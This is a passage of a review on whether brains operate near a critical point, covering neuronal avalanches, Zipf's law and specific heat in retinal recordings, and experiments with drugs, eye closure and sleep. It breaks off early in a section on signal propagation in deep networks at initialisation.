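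But Beggs argues that living networks differ from coin tosses and unconnected neurons in three ways: their signs of criticality depend on connections between neurons, they transmit information, and their activity has long-range temporal correlations. Researchers measure these correlations with the Hurst exponent H, where the standard deviation of a signal grows as L^H over a time window of length L. A process without memory has H = 0.5, and recordings from the human scalp have given values between 0.55 and 0.85.

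The first property counts against unconnected neurons, because drugs that interfere with synapses disrupt the power laws in living tissue. It does not exclude a shared input, which also reaches neurons through synapses. It also does not exclude the Brunel network, which passes the avalanche tests far from a transition but depends on its connections to produce bursts. The third property is not decisive either, because Beggs allows that a feedback term might give a random walk long-range correlations.

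Touboul and Destexhe raised a separate objection about computation, having found that the entropy of the Brunel network's firing patterns did not peak at a transition. Beggs replies that the relevant quantity is mutual information. To measure it, Beggs switched off the background input, activated different numbers of neurons and calculated how much the response revealed about how many had been activated. The mutual information peaked at an inhibitory strength that approached g = 2.95 as the networks grew. In a network of 8,000 neurons, activity also faded most slowly at g = 2.99.

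So the Brunel network has a boundary where it transmits this kind of signal best, at least when background input is weak. Adding noise lowered the peak in transmission. This result doesn't support the avalanche tests, because the network that passed them had g = 5, well away from the boundary.

To classify a system that shows power laws, Beggs proposes intervening in it as well as recording from it. An experimenter would first block the source of randomness and then weaken the connections, checking each time whether the signs of criticality persist. This would distinguish networks in which the signs depend on interactions from those in which they come from an input, but it would not show that the interacting network is at a phase boundary.

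### Slow resources and long-range order

Sipling and colleagues propose that the brain is an interacting network that has power laws but no critical point. Neurons need energy and neurotransmitter to fire, and these resources recover much more slowly than neurons fire. The level of resources therefore depends on past activity and acts as a physical memory of it.

Sun, Sipling and colleagues (2024), in *Memory in neural activity*, simulated the idea on a square grid whose sites each represent thousands of neurons. Apart from a negligible constant input, the activity ρ and the resources R at each site follow

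dρ/dt = (R − a)ρ + bρ² − cρ³ + exchange with neighbours + noise,

dR/dt = δ − Rρ/τ_D + noise.

Resources promote activity, activity uses them up, and they refill at a constant rate δ. The control parameter is τ_D, the timescale of depletion, measured in units of the time activity takes to spread between neighbouring sites.

When τ_D was below about 25, the grid stayed quiet apart from small flickers. Above about 82, it was permanently active. Between these values, waves of activity swept across the grid, and avalanche sizes and durations approximately followed power laws whose exponents fitted the crackling relation. After rescaling, the distributions for grids of 4,096 to 262,144 sites roughly coincided, which suggests that only grid size limited the avalanches.

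The upper limit follows from the equations for a single site without noise. Such a site alternates between bursts and recovery only if its steady state is unstable, which requires

τ_D < (b/2cδ)(a − b²/4c).

With the values used in the simulations (a = c = 1, b = 1.5 and δ = 0.004), this gives 82.0. Depletion and spreading together produce the long-range correlations. Each burst leaves an area with few resources, which affects later bursts there and, as activity spreads, in neighbouring areas. Over many cycles, this makes distant sites depend on one another.

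Sun and colleagues conclude that power laws occur throughout a phase, which they call memory-induced long-range order, rather than at a boundary between phases. The range from 25 to 82 spans more than a factor of three, so the brain would not need precise tuning to stay within it. Sipling and colleagues add that this phase has all three properties Beggs requires. Their evidence for the third, information processing, comes from computing systems designed to exploit the same effect, not from brains.

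The interpretation can be disputed. Sun and colleagues adapted their equations from *Landau-Ginzburg theory of cortex dynamics* (2018), which places scale-free avalanches at the edge of synchronisation, a phase boundary. They reply that anyone who explains such a wide range as a blurred critical point must first show that the point exists. But their power laws were imperfect, since the distributions matched less well near the ends of the range and some had extra peaks from waves that crossed the grid more than once. Sun and colleagues also grouped events into avalanches by spatial adjacency, whereas most experiments use time bins alone, so their exponents are hard to compare with recordings.

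Sipling and colleagues suggest an experiment that could show whether cultured neurons are at a critical point or inside a phase of long-range order. The drug 2-deoxyglucose slows the production of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Adding it gradually to the culture should slow the recovery of synaptic vesicles, the packets that hold neurotransmitter. Electrodes would record avalanches while optical sensors tracked the vesicles. If the culture starts at a critical point, the distribution of avalanche sizes should soon change from a power law to an exponential. If it starts inside a phase of long-range order, the power law should persist over a wide range of recovery times.

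The experiment would need a large electrode array. Even at m = 0.9, the power law would extend beyond an array of 60 electrodes, so the recordings might not change even after the culture had moved well away from the critical point. A Griffiths phase would also preserve power laws over a range of parameters. If the power law disappeared, the experimenters would have to show that the drug had not simply made the neurons less excitable, because a shortage of energy affects more than vesicle recovery.

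## Zipf's law and specific heat as signs of criticality

Avalanche analysis tracks how activity spreads over time. A second approach is to measure how often each pattern of activity occurs, ignoring the order of events. The best-known evidence from this approach comes from the retina, where researchers can record many of the ganglion cells (the output cells) in a small patch at once.

### Zipf's law for activity patterns

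For each time bin of about 20 milliseconds, researchers write 1 for every neuron that fires and 0 for every neuron that doesn't, so N neurons give a pattern of N digits. They rank the patterns by frequency. Under Zipf's law, which is best known from word frequencies, a pattern's probability is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common pattern occurs a tenth as often as the most common one.

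Mora and Bialek explained the link between Zipf's law and critical points in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?*. They define the energy of a pattern as E = −ln P, so rare patterns have high energy. A pattern's rank is the number of patterns with energy up to its own, and the entropy S(E) is the logarithm of that number. Taking logarithms of Zipf's law then gives S(E) = E, apart from a constant. This means that when the probability falls tenfold, the number of patterns at least that probable rises tenfold.

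In most large systems, the rarity of individual patterns balances their number at only one energy, and nearly all the patterns that occur have energies close to it. This energy is proportional to N, but the patterns' energies vary by only about √N. Under Zipf's law the balance holds at every energy, so the variation is proportional to N. Energy fluctuations are also unusually large at critical points, where the specific heat of an infinite system can diverge.

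### Maximum-entropy models and an artificial temperature

Tkačik, Mora and colleagues (2014), in *Thermodynamics for a network of neurons*, applied these ideas to 160 ganglion cells from a salamander retina shown a film of fish. They estimated that the cells' activity was spread over about 17 million patterns, a hundred times the number of bins they had recorded. Most patterns in the data occurred only once, so counting could not give their probabilities.

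They therefore fitted maximum-entropy models, which are as random as possible while still matching chosen averages from the data. Their models matched each cell's firing rate, the correlation between each pair of cells, and the distribution of the number of cells active at once. They then introduced an artificial temperature T:

P_T(x) ∝ P(x)^(1/T).

At T = 1 the model describes the real data. Raising T makes all patterns more equally probable, and lowering it concentrates the probability on the most common pattern, which is usually silence. The specific heat is the variance of the log-probability per neuron:

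c(T) = Var[ln P_T(x)] / N.

This variance is zero if all patterns are equally probable or if only one ever occurs, so for almost any data the curve peaks between these extremes. For independent neurons that each fire in 3% of bins, the peak is at T = 1.45 and has a height of 0.44, however many neurons there are. But in the salamander data, the peak grew and moved towards T = 1 as Tkačik and colleagues increased the number of cells from 20 to 120. A specific heat that grows with system size is a classic sign of a critical point, and the peak's movement towards T = 1 suggested that the real retina was close to such a point. The researchers proposed that adaptation to visual input tunes the retina to this state.

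Because the method ignores the order of events, shuffling the time bins would destroy any avalanches but leave the specific heat unchanged. *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality* (2025) still uses a specific heat peak near T = 1 to identify criticality, but also examines how the peak relates to avalanches.

### How a shared influence produces Zipf's law

The latent variables that can produce power-law avalanches can also produce Zipf's law, as Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013) showed in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*. The simplest case can be solved exactly. Suppose N neurons fire independently with the same probability p, which changes from bin to bin and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The probability of a particular pattern with K active neurons is

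P = ∫₀¹ p^K (1 − p)^(N−K) dp = 1 / [(N + 1) C(N, K)],

where C(N, K) is the number of patterns with K active neurons. With 100 neurons there are 100 patterns with one active neuron and 4,950 with two. Each of the 4,950 is 49.5 times rarer than each of the 100, which is the balance that Zipf's law requires. Yet the neurons do not interact, and nobody has tuned anything.

The values of p need not be equally likely. When N is large, nearly all of the integral comes from values of p close to r = K/N, the fraction of neurons that are active. The energy of the pattern is then about N·H(r), where

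H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The logarithm of the number of such patterns is also about N·H(r), so energy and entropy match. The distribution of p adds only small corrections, as long as it is broad and does not narrow as N grows. There must also be far more neurons than hidden variables. In calculations for 100 neurons, Schwab and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the hidden variable from 0.1 to 100. Zipf's law failed at 0.1 but held closely from 1 to 100. It also appeared in simulations where the neurons differed from one another and interacted.

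Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf’s Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, derived an exact relation between a pattern's rank r(E) and its energy:

ln r(E) = E + ln P_S(E),

where P_S is a smoothed version of the distribution of energies. If the energies span 50 units, even a tenfold variation in P_S moves the curve by only 2.3. The distribution of energies therefore has to be broad, but it need not be flat. A latent variable broadens it by mixing many narrow distributions centred on different energies.

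Their argument requires that the hidden variable push the entropies of most neurons up or down together, and that the combined distribution have no large gaps. They tested this on 30 ganglion cells from a mouse retina under full-field illumination. Firing was strong just after the stimulus began and then faded. The whole recording followed Zipf's law, but the patterns from any one moment after the stimulus followed it less closely or not at all, as expected if the changing firing rate produces the law.

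This explanation does not fit every case. Aitchison and colleagues also analysed antibody sequences from 14 zebrafish, with sequence length as the latent variable. Length explained less than half of the variation in energy in 12 of the fish, and Zipf's law held even among sequences of the same length, so it needed another cause.

A system at a true critical point can also fail to follow Zipf's law. According to *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023), fluctuations at the critical point of a mean-field model are too small to produce the law in datasets of realistic size. An experimenter who relies on Zipf's law could therefore miss this kind of critical point, and could also mistakenly report criticality in neurons that merely share an input.

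### The case for the retina

Tkačik and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt the latent-variable explanation. One is that many models of interacting neurons are mathematically identical to models of independent neurons in a fluctuating field. Such a model is usually critical only if the field's variance takes a particular value, so calling the field an input moves the tuning to the input without removing it. This objection does not apply to a broadly distributed external influence, because Schwab and colleagues showed that its exact variance hardly matters.

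Tkačik and colleagues also tried to rule out the film as the common cause. The specific heat had a similar growing peak when the retina viewed flickering checkerboards or a uniformly flickering screen. They argued that a checkerboard should involve too many hidden variables for Schwab and colleagues' explanation to work. They also shuffled the repeats of the film separately for each cell, which preserved each cell's average response to the film but removed any other coordination. The probability that all 160 cells were silent fell from 0.210 to 0.200, a difference of about ten standard errors. The film therefore does not explain all the correlations, but to rule out a shared input as the cause of the peak, the test would have to show that the shuffled data lack one, and it does not.

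Another argument for tuning was that strengthening or weakening the correlations, with firing rates held fixed, moved the model away from the critical relation between energy and entropy. *The structured ‘low temperature’ phase of the retinal population code* reports a conflicting result. Reducing the pairwise correlations by more than half did not significantly change the specific heat. The paper concludes that the evidence counts against a critical point in the retina.

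### A simulated retina with no lateral connections

Nonnenmacher, Behrens and colleagues (2017), in *Signatures of criticality arise from random subsampling in simple population models*, applied the specific-heat test to 316 simulated ganglion cells responding to natural images. Neighbouring cells received input from overlapping parts of each image and shared some random noise, but no cell influenced another.

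They drew random groups of 20 to 120 cells, fitted the same kind of maximum-entropy model that Tkačik and colleagues used, and calculated the specific heat. The peak again grew with the number of cells and moved towards T = 1. The curves reported for the salamander therefore do not require connections between ganglion cells or any mechanism that tunes the retina.

To find out why, they used a beta-binomial model. In each bin, the model draws one firing probability p from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and every neuron then fires independently with that probability. The average firing probability is μ = a/(a + b), and the correlation between any two neurons is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). Fitting the model to the simulated retina gave a = 0.38 and b = 12.35, so μ = 3% and ρ = 0.073. The fitted values did not change systematically with the number of cells.

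The number of active neurons, K, has variance

Var(K) = Nμ(1 − μ)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

When firing is sparse, each additional active neuron lowers the log-probability of a pattern by roughly the same amount. The specific heat at T = 1 is therefore roughly proportional to Var(K)/N, which grows linearly with N if ρ stays the same. For weak correlations, the slope of the specific heat against N is ρμ(1 − μ)[ln((1 − μ)/μ)]². Stronger correlations increase the slope, but no value of ρ is special.

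The same model explains why the peak approaches T = 1. At T = 1, the energy and entropy of patterns with a fraction r of active neurons are both about N·H(r), so they cancel. Changing T rescales the energy but not the number of patterns, so the two no longer cancel, and the difference grows with N. Probability then concentrates on patterns with about half the neurons active at higher temperatures, and on silence or full activity at lower ones. In both cases, the specific heat stops growing as N increases. The only exceptions Nonnenmacher and colleagues found among models with interchangeable neurons were independent neurons and the maximum-entropy model that matches only the average firing rate and pairwise correlation.

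### Why random subsampling guarantees the growth

Researchers choose the groups at random from a recording, so the expected average correlation between pairs equals the average over the whole recording, whatever the group's size. This is true even if only neighbouring cells are correlated.

For example, suppose 100 cells form ten clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between cells in the same cluster and none between cells in different clusters. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.045. The table shows the variance of K, relative to that of independent cells, for random samples and for samples built up one whole cluster at a time.

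| Cells analysed | Average correlation, random sample | Relative variance, random sample | Average correlation, whole clusters | Relative variance, whole clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.045 | 1.9 | 0.24 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 0.045 | 3.2 | 0.09 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 5.5 | 0.045 | 5.5 |

Random sampling makes specific heat grow steadily in a system whose correlations extend over only ten cells. Nonnenmacher and colleagues found a similar difference between sampling methods in their simulated retina. When they added neighbouring cells instead of random ones, the growth slowed for natural images and checkerboards but stayed linear for full-field flicker, which drives all the cells together.

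The specific-heat test therefore cannot determine whether the real retina is critical. The two sides make opposite predictions about adaptation. Tkačik and colleagues expect a sudden change in visual input to push the retina away from criticality and adaptation to bring it back. Nonnenmacher and colleagues expect adaptation to weaken the signs of criticality, because it usually lowers firing rates and correlations.

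The peak also depends on which averages the model matches. Hegade (2026), in *Higher-order interactions renormalize the thermodynamic signature of neural population codes*, added interactions between triplets of cells to models of up to 20 ganglion cells. The peak then grew about 16% more slowly with population size in a salamander retina and about 55% faster in a marmoset retina. When the marmoset's time bins were halved, adding the triplet interactions slowed the growth there too. Most of the change came from how many cells fired together rather than which ones.

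### Why fitted models end up near critical points

The fitting procedure can also favour models near a critical point. Mastromatteo and Marsili (2011), in *On the criticality of inferred models*, based their argument on the fact that a finite data set cannot distinguish two models whose predictions are too similar. Near a critical point, a small change in a parameter changes the predictions a lot. If the susceptibility to one parameter is 100 times larger there, changes one tenth the size become detectable, so the same interval contains ten times as many distinguishable models. A model whose parameters are close to their critical values can therefore still be separated from the critical point by many distinguishable models.

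Mastromatteo and Marsili found the same sign of criticality in trading on the New York Stock Exchange. They recorded whether each of 100 stocks traded in time bins of 24 to 30 seconds and fitted a pairwise model, whose specific heat peaked near the temperature that corresponded to the data. They call this closeness to a critical point only apparent.

*Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons* (Carcamo and Lynn, 2026) extended the argument to 146 recordings, each of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 mouse neurons. The model fitted to each recording matches only the average activity and the total strength of correlations. Its two parameters are a bias h towards firing or silence and a coupling λ between all pairs of neurons, and it has a phase boundary at h = 0 for λ above 1. The fitted models all lay near this boundary, although the recordings' correlation strengths differed by nearly two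 orders of magnitude. Models fitted to shuffled recordings, which had no correlations, did not lie near it.

In the formula that Carcamo and Lynn derived for large populations, population size alone has this effect. If activity is written as +1 and silence as −1, an average of −0.94 means that 3% of neurons are active. With that average and a total correlation strength of 10, the formula gives h = −0.0031 for 1,000 neurons and −0.00043 for 10,000. The model of the larger population is therefore about seven times closer to the boundary, although both measured quantities are the same.

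Two features of this model make it weak evidence about brains. First, activity jumps at the boundary, so the boundary is not critical in the strict sense. Second, the model accounts for strong correlations by switching between two states. In the 1,000-neuron example, about 97% of neurons are active in roughly 0.3% of bins, which is unrealistic for a healthy cortex. Carcamo and Lynn acknowledge that the model misses many features of neural activity.

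### Zipf's law as a sign of informative data

Marsili, Mastromatteo and Yasser Roudi gave Zipf's law a more positive interpretation in *On sampling and modeling complex systems* (2013). They asked which description of a system reveals the most about it when data are limited. Suppose a researcher sorts eight observations into categories. If every observation has its own category, or all eight share one, category size does not distinguish between the observations. If the categories contain 4, 2, 1 and 1 observations, the size of a randomly chosen observation's category carries 1.5 bits of information.

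They use this quantity to measure how informative a sample is. For a given level of detail, measured by the entropy of the categories, the most informative samples have power-law frequencies, including Zipf's law. Zipf's law could therefore appear because someone chose variables that reveal a wide range of behaviour. By extension, it could appear in a network that has learned a good representation of its surroundings.

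Under this interpretation, the statistics may still reflect something useful about how a system represents the world, but they no longer support the claim that it is near a phase boundary, because the argument involves no dynamics and no control parameter. The result also depends partly on the experimenter's choice of cells and bin width. Zipf's law doesn't prove that a system has learned well either, since unconnected neurons with a shared, varying firing rate follow it without having learned anything. A direct test would compare networks before and after learning, with their inputs held fixed, and check whether those closer to Zipf's law also represent the relevant features of the input more accurately.

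## Experiments that push living networks towards or away from criticality

Recordings alone cannot show whether a network's performance depends on its distance from criticality, so experimenters have tried to change that distance by applying drugs, closing one eye or preventing sleep.

### Drugs that change excitation and inhibition

The first theoretical prediction to be tested directly was that dynamic range peaks at the critical point. Shew, Yang and colleagues (2009) tested it in *Neuronal Avalanches Imply Maximum Dynamic Range in Cortical Networks at Criticality*. They grew slices of rat cortex on grids of 60 electrodes, together with slices of a midbrain area that supplies dopamine. They recorded an hour of spontaneous activity, then gave electric shocks of 6 to 200 microamperes through one electrode, 40 times at each strength. They measured the response by adding up the sizes of the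 voltage dips on the other electrodes during the next half second. They repeated the procedure after adding either picrotoxin, which blocks inhibition, or drugs that block excitation (AP5, usually with DNQX).

Their measure of distance, κ, compares the sizes of spontaneous bursts with a power law of exponent 3/2. For each of ten sizes, they calculated the fraction of bursts that should be smaller according to the power law, then subtracted the fraction that were. They averaged the ten differences and added 1, so a perfect match gives κ = 1. An excess of small bursts lowers κ, and an excess of large ones raises it. In a simulated branching network, κ closely tracked the branching ratio.

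| Treatment | Recordings | Average κ | Dynamic range | Strongest ÷ weakest distinguishable shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less excitation | 10 | 0.81 | 3.4 dB | 2.2 |
| None | 28 | 1.14 | 5.0 dB | 3.2 |
| Less inhibition | 9 | 1.51 | 2.4 dB | 1.7 |

Weak shocks had little effect when excitation was reduced, but when inhibition was reduced, even fairly weak shocks produced a nearly maximal response. When Shew and colleagues plotted all the recordings together, dynamic range peaked close to κ = 1. Most cultures returned to their usual state about a day after the drug was gone, so lasting damage does not explain the result.

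However, the peak in dynamic range does not require a phase boundary. Any network that misses weak inputs when it is too quiet and saturates when it is too excitable will have its widest range somewhere in between. κ and dynamic range would also probably change together even without a critical point, because a culture that turns many of its spontaneous events into giant bursts is likely to do the same with a shock. The untreated cultures averaged κ = 1.14, so it is hard to distinguish a peak at the boundary from a peak at whatever state healthy cultures grow into.

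In *Information capacity and transmission are maximized in balanced cortical networks*, Shew, Yang and colleagues (2010) used the same drugs to study how varied the activity patterns were. For each burst they noted which electrodes were active, then calculated the entropy of these patterns in 47 hour-long recordings. Entropy peaked at κ = 1.16 with all 60 electrodes and at 1.01 when they merged neighbouring electrodes into 16 sites. The mutual information between ten shock strengths and the responses also peaked near κ = 1.

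They explained the entropy peak by two opposing effects. The entropy of 16 independent sites is 4.6 bits if each takes part in 5% of bursts and 13 bits if each takes part in 25%. More excitation therefore increases variety at first, but it also makes the sites' activity more correlated, which reduces variety. In the cultures, the two effects balanced when each site took part in about a quarter of the bursts. Shuffling the data to remove correlations raised the entropy almost to the limit set by the activity and the number of bursts. Activity and correlation are therefore enough to explain the peak, and both changed whenever the drugs changed κ.

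The estimates of mutual information are also biased upwards, because each culture gave only 400 responses, 40 for each shock strength. If every response were unique, the measured entropy would be log₂ 400 = 8.6 bits overall and log₂ 40 = 5.3 bits for a single strength. The estimated mutual information would be the difference, 3.3 bits, which is the maximum for ten strengths, even if the responses were unrelated to the shock. This bias is largest where responses are most varied, which is also near κ = 1. Merging the electrodes into 16 sites reduces the bias, and the peak survived, but testing random data with the same variety would show how much of the peak is real.

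Drugs also have side effects, so natural changes of state are a useful comparison. Gautam, Hoang and colleagues (2015), in *Maximizing Sensory Dynamic Range by Tuning the Cortical State to Criticality*, recorded responses to whisker movements in rats under urethane. The cortex often drifted on its own between weakly correlated activity and large, strongly correlated fluctuations, and the team also shifted it by manipulating inhibition. Dynamic range was greatest in one particular state. This makes drug side effects a less likely explanation, but correlations still varied with the supposed distance from criticality.

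Performance near the critical point can be better on one task and worse on another. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* (2017) describes recordings from the visual cortex of turtle brains, kept alive outside the body with an eye attached. When a film began after darkness, the cortex first responded intensely, in a state far from criticality, and then adapted to a state near it. Discrimination between stimuli was better after adaptation, but detection was better during the initial response. These results fit poorly with the theory of dynamic range, in which a critical network's main advantage is its response to faint inputs, and fit better with the simulations in which the best distance from criticality depended on the task.

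### Closing one eye

If criticality is a set-point, a brain should return to it after a disturbance. Zhengyu Ma, Keith Hengen and colleagues tested this in 2019 by recording spikes in the visual cortex of freely behaving rats for nine days. They measured criticality by how well the avalanche exponents satisfied the crackling relation. Under normal conditions, the relation held in both light and darkness. After they closed one eye, the exponents deviated strongly from the relation, then satisfied it again within one to two days.

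According to WashU, the disruption came more than a day before firing rates changed, and individual neurons were firing less by the time the critical statistics returned. A change in average firing rate therefore cannot explain the disruption, nor can a return to normal firing explain the recovery. In the team's models, inhibitory neurons largely accounted for the regulation.

*Self-organized criticality as a fundamental property of neural systems* (2014) argues that this kind of disruption and return strongly supports criticality, because power laws produced by noise or by the way tissue filters signals should not depend on the state of the network. But noise and filtering are not the only alternatives to criticality. Sipling and colleagues point out that their slow-resource model also predicts a delay before power laws return. A severe disturbance erases the slow variables' record of past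 activity, and that record takes time to rebuild even if no critical point attracts the network.

Whether this explains the rats' recovery depends on which slow variable is involved. Sipling and colleagues give recovery times of seconds for synaptic vesicles, seconds to minutes for ATP, and hours to days for homeostatic synaptic scaling, in which neurons adjust the strength of their synapses. Of these, only synaptic scaling is slow enough to explain a recovery that takes a day or more. If scaling is the slow variable, both explanations involve regulation, and they differ mainly in what the cortex regulates and whether a phase boundary lies nearby.

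Closing an eye also changes the input that many neurons share, and in models of unconnected neurons, shared input can determine whether the crackling relation holds. The change in input could therefore explain the disruption. The recovery is harder to explain this way because the eye stayed closed, unless the cortex adapted to its new input. Correlations between pairs of neurons also recover during prolonged visual deprivation. If the cortex regulates these correlations, it might restore the avalanche exponents as a by-product.

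### Waking and sleep

Hengen's laboratory next asked whether ordinary experience disturbs criticality. *Sleep Restores an Optimal Computational Regime in Cortical Networks* (Xu, 2024) proposes that waking gradually moves cortical networks away from criticality and that sleep brings them back. Yifan Xu and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of eight rats for 10 to 14 days and again measured deviation from the crackling relation. The deviation grew with time awake and was smaller during waking periods that followed more sleep. Keeping the rats awake for an extra 90 minutes increased it, although average firing rates did not change with time awake. The deviation was also a better predictor of when the rats would sleep than slow-wave activity, the usual measure of the need for sleep.

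A second measure, d₂, complicates this account. In the same rats, Sooter and colleagues found that d₂ was lowest during waking and highest in deep sleep. They suggest that avalanche analysis had shown little difference between the two states because it ignores quiet periods. Both results could be true if deep sleep moves the cortex away from criticality while restoring the conditions for it to return on waking. Researchers could check this by measuring d₂ only during waking and seeing whether it rises with hours awake.

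Sooter and colleagues also found that d₂ predicted muscle activity, even within a single state of sleep or waking. In *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026) separated the activity of thousands of neurons in awake mice into overlapping avalanches and found that those linked to arousal were closest to the critical point. A treatment that makes an animal sleepier or more alert may therefore change both its apparent distance from criticality and its performance, without the first change causing the second.

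Evidence from people suggests that sleep loss moves the brain away from criticality, but in which direction is uncertain. *Decline of long-range temporal correlations in the human brain during sustained wakefulness* (2017) reports that activity recorded from the scalp loses its long-range correlations in time as people stay awake. It suggests that this may explain why their thinking deteriorates, but does not test the link.

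*Inhibitory Decay and Supercritical Brain Dynamics During Sleep Deprivation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans from each of 26 people who were kept awake for 36 hours. fMRI tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The average branching ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.08. Time awake explained about 13% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between people. The ratio reached nearly 1.2 in visual and sensorimotor networks but stayed close to 1 in the limbic network, which is involved in emotion and memory.

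Zhang and colleagues interpret the rise as a move into the supercritical phase, but their method cannot show where the boundary was. They chose the threshold for detecting events so that the first scan had a branching ratio near 1 and a size exponent near 1.5. The scans therefore measure change from a starting point that they had defined as critical.

Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratios between event counts in successive time bins. This average can also exceed 1 without any overall growth in activity. If the counts alternate between 100 and 150, the ratios alternate between 1.5 and 0.67, and their average is 1.08. Larger fluctuations between bins can therefore raise the average in a network that is not supercritical.

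The share of brain locations strongly correlated with more than 300 others also rose after a night without sleep, from 7% to 20%. When more locations become active together, avalanches grow even if each location is active as often as before. Drowsiness could have had this effect. The researchers watched the participants on video but did not record the brain waves that would have revealed brief episodes of sleep.

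Branching ratio and avalanche size rose with how sleepy people felt, but were largely unrelated to how often they failed to respond in a test of attention. Zhang and colleagues also simulated 1,000 neurons whose inhibitory connections weakened by 1% for every hour awake. The simulation makes weaker inhibition a plausible cause of the changes in the scans. It does not show that weaker inhibition would raise the branching ratio, because the researchers inferred the network's state indirectly, from the power of fast oscillations.

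### Learning and cognitive performance

In 2023 Forough Habibollahi and colleagues analysed cultured cortical neurons connected to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrodes stimulated the culture according to the ball's position, and the culture's activity moved the paddle. The neurons were closer to criticality during the game than at rest, and cultures nearer to criticality tended to play better. But being near criticality was not enough for a culture to learn without feedback on its actions.

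The experimenters in this study changed the input and measured distance from criticality as one of the outcomes. A game delivers structured stimulation to many neurons at once, which can itself produce signs of criticality. Better play also changes the stimulation, because the ball stays in play for longer, so the correlation between criticality and performance could reflect causation in either direction.

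Hengen described two more direct links to learning, both unpublished, in the July 2025 interview with Middlebrooks. The first comes from young ferrets, whose visual neurons need experience to become selective for the direction of movement. Steve Van Hooser of Brandeis University showed the animals the same moving pattern for 8 to 12 hours and measured how far their neurons shifted towards it. Shew later analysed the recordings. Hengen said that ferrets closer to criticality beforehand changed more, and that distance from criticality accounted for 99% of the variation between animals (R² = 0.99).

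Hengen did not say how many ferrets were tested. Two unrelated quantities would give an R² that high about 6% of the time with three animals, but almost never with ten. Even a reliable correlation could come from differences in maturity, since a more developed visual cortex might be both closer to criticality and better able to learn from the pattern.

The second statement concerns mice that learned to hunt cockroaches. Hengen said that James McGregor, a researcher in the laboratory, had brought mice closer to criticality than normal by altering their sleep. He said these mice learned complex tasks in about a fifth of the usual time. They were as frightened as other mice on the first attempt, but mastered the hunt after one or two trials instead of several days. McGregor had tested 20 or 30 animals. Hengen withheld the method because the work was awaiting publication. WashU also reports faster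 learning after a sleep intervention in mice bred to have symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, but gives no figures.

If the effect holds up, it is large and comes from an intervention, which makes it more relevant to cause than any correlation. It still would not show that criticality was responsible, because better sleep could directly improve memory, alertness and motivation. The mice would then learn faster even if their distance from criticality made no difference.

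Paul Manuel Müller, Christian Meisel and colleagues studied people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in their brains for medical reasons. In 2023 they reported that correlations in brain activity across time and space were weaker in deep sleep and under higher doses of antiepileptic drugs. In 2025 they linked activity closer to criticality with better scores on cognitive tests. The drugs offer a possible way to link distance from criticality to cognitive performance, because they reduce excitability and often slow thinking. But doctors chose the doses rather than assigning them at random. Patients who need more medication often have more severe epilepsy, which can itself impair cognition, and many of these drugs also cause drowsiness.

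### Controls that could isolate the effect of criticality

Drugs and sleep loss can change firing rates, correlations and arousal as well as distance from criticality. Average firing stayed constant in Xu's rats, but that rules out only the change in firing rates. An experiment needs to vary connection strength while holding the other factors steady, or vary one of those factors while keeping connection strength fixed.

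Firing rate is the easiest to control. Wilting and Priesemann matched the firing rates of their simulated networks by adjusting the outside input. An experimenter could do the same in a culture by weakening excitatory synapses with a drug and adding random stimulation until the original firing rate returned. If dynamic range stayed low, reduced firing could not be the reason. Untreated cultures would need the same random stimulation, since background input can mask weak signals regardless of the network's state.

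To test the role of correlations, the experimenter could instead deliver a slow, shared signal to all the neurons and leave the synapses unchanged. This might move κ or d₂ closer to its critical value without moving the network closer to a phase boundary. If the signal improved performance as much as strengthening the connections did, for the same change in κ or d₂, then being closer to a boundary would not be needed to explain the improvement.

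Arousal is a problem only in whole animals. Applying a drug to a small area of cortex would leave most of the brain unaffected, and researchers could check for general drowsiness with a task that does not depend on that area. For sleep loss, the strongest test would be to keep an animal awake until its learning suffered, then bring the relevant area back towards criticality without letting the animal sleep. If the hypothesis is right, learning should recover, at least in part.

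None of these controls locates the boundary. To find it, researchers would need to test many doses on both sides of the untreated state and use a measure of the transition that does not rely on avalanches, such as how long the network takes to recover from a brief pulse. If networks perform best at the boundary, performance should peak at the dose where recovery is slowest, even in cultures that are not at the boundary when untreated.

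## Deep networks at initialisation: the boundary between vanishing and exploding signals

Engineers choose the starting weights of a deep network, so they can calculate where a phase boundary lies and place the network on it. Because they know every parameter and can record every unit, they largely avoid the problems with subsampling, time bins and unobserved inputs that make brain recordings hard to interpret. They can also change the weights while keeping the input fixed, and repeat the test on hundreds of newly initialised networks.

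Before training, the weights are random numbers. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the network's error would change if that weight changed. The computer calculates the gradients backwards, from the last layer to the first. A deep network can therefore fail either because differences between inputs are lost before the last layer or because gradients are lost before they reach the first.

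### How signals change from layer to layer

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated what happens to signals in networks with very wide layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the N units in the previous layer, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function φ to the result. The weights have mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and the biases have variance σ_b².

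Because each sum has many independent terms, the sums in a layer follow a bell curve, and their variance q is enough to describe it. From one layer to the next,

q_next = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard normal variable and E denotes its average. With the hyperbolic tangent as activation function, q settles at a steady value q*, often within four layers. The network soon loses the overall strength of an input, so what matters is whether the difference between two inputs survives.

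Suppose two inputs lead to slightly different sums at each unit. The activation function multiplies each difference by its slope, φ′, and the next layer adds up N of the results with random weights. Each layer therefore multiplies the average squared difference by

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²].

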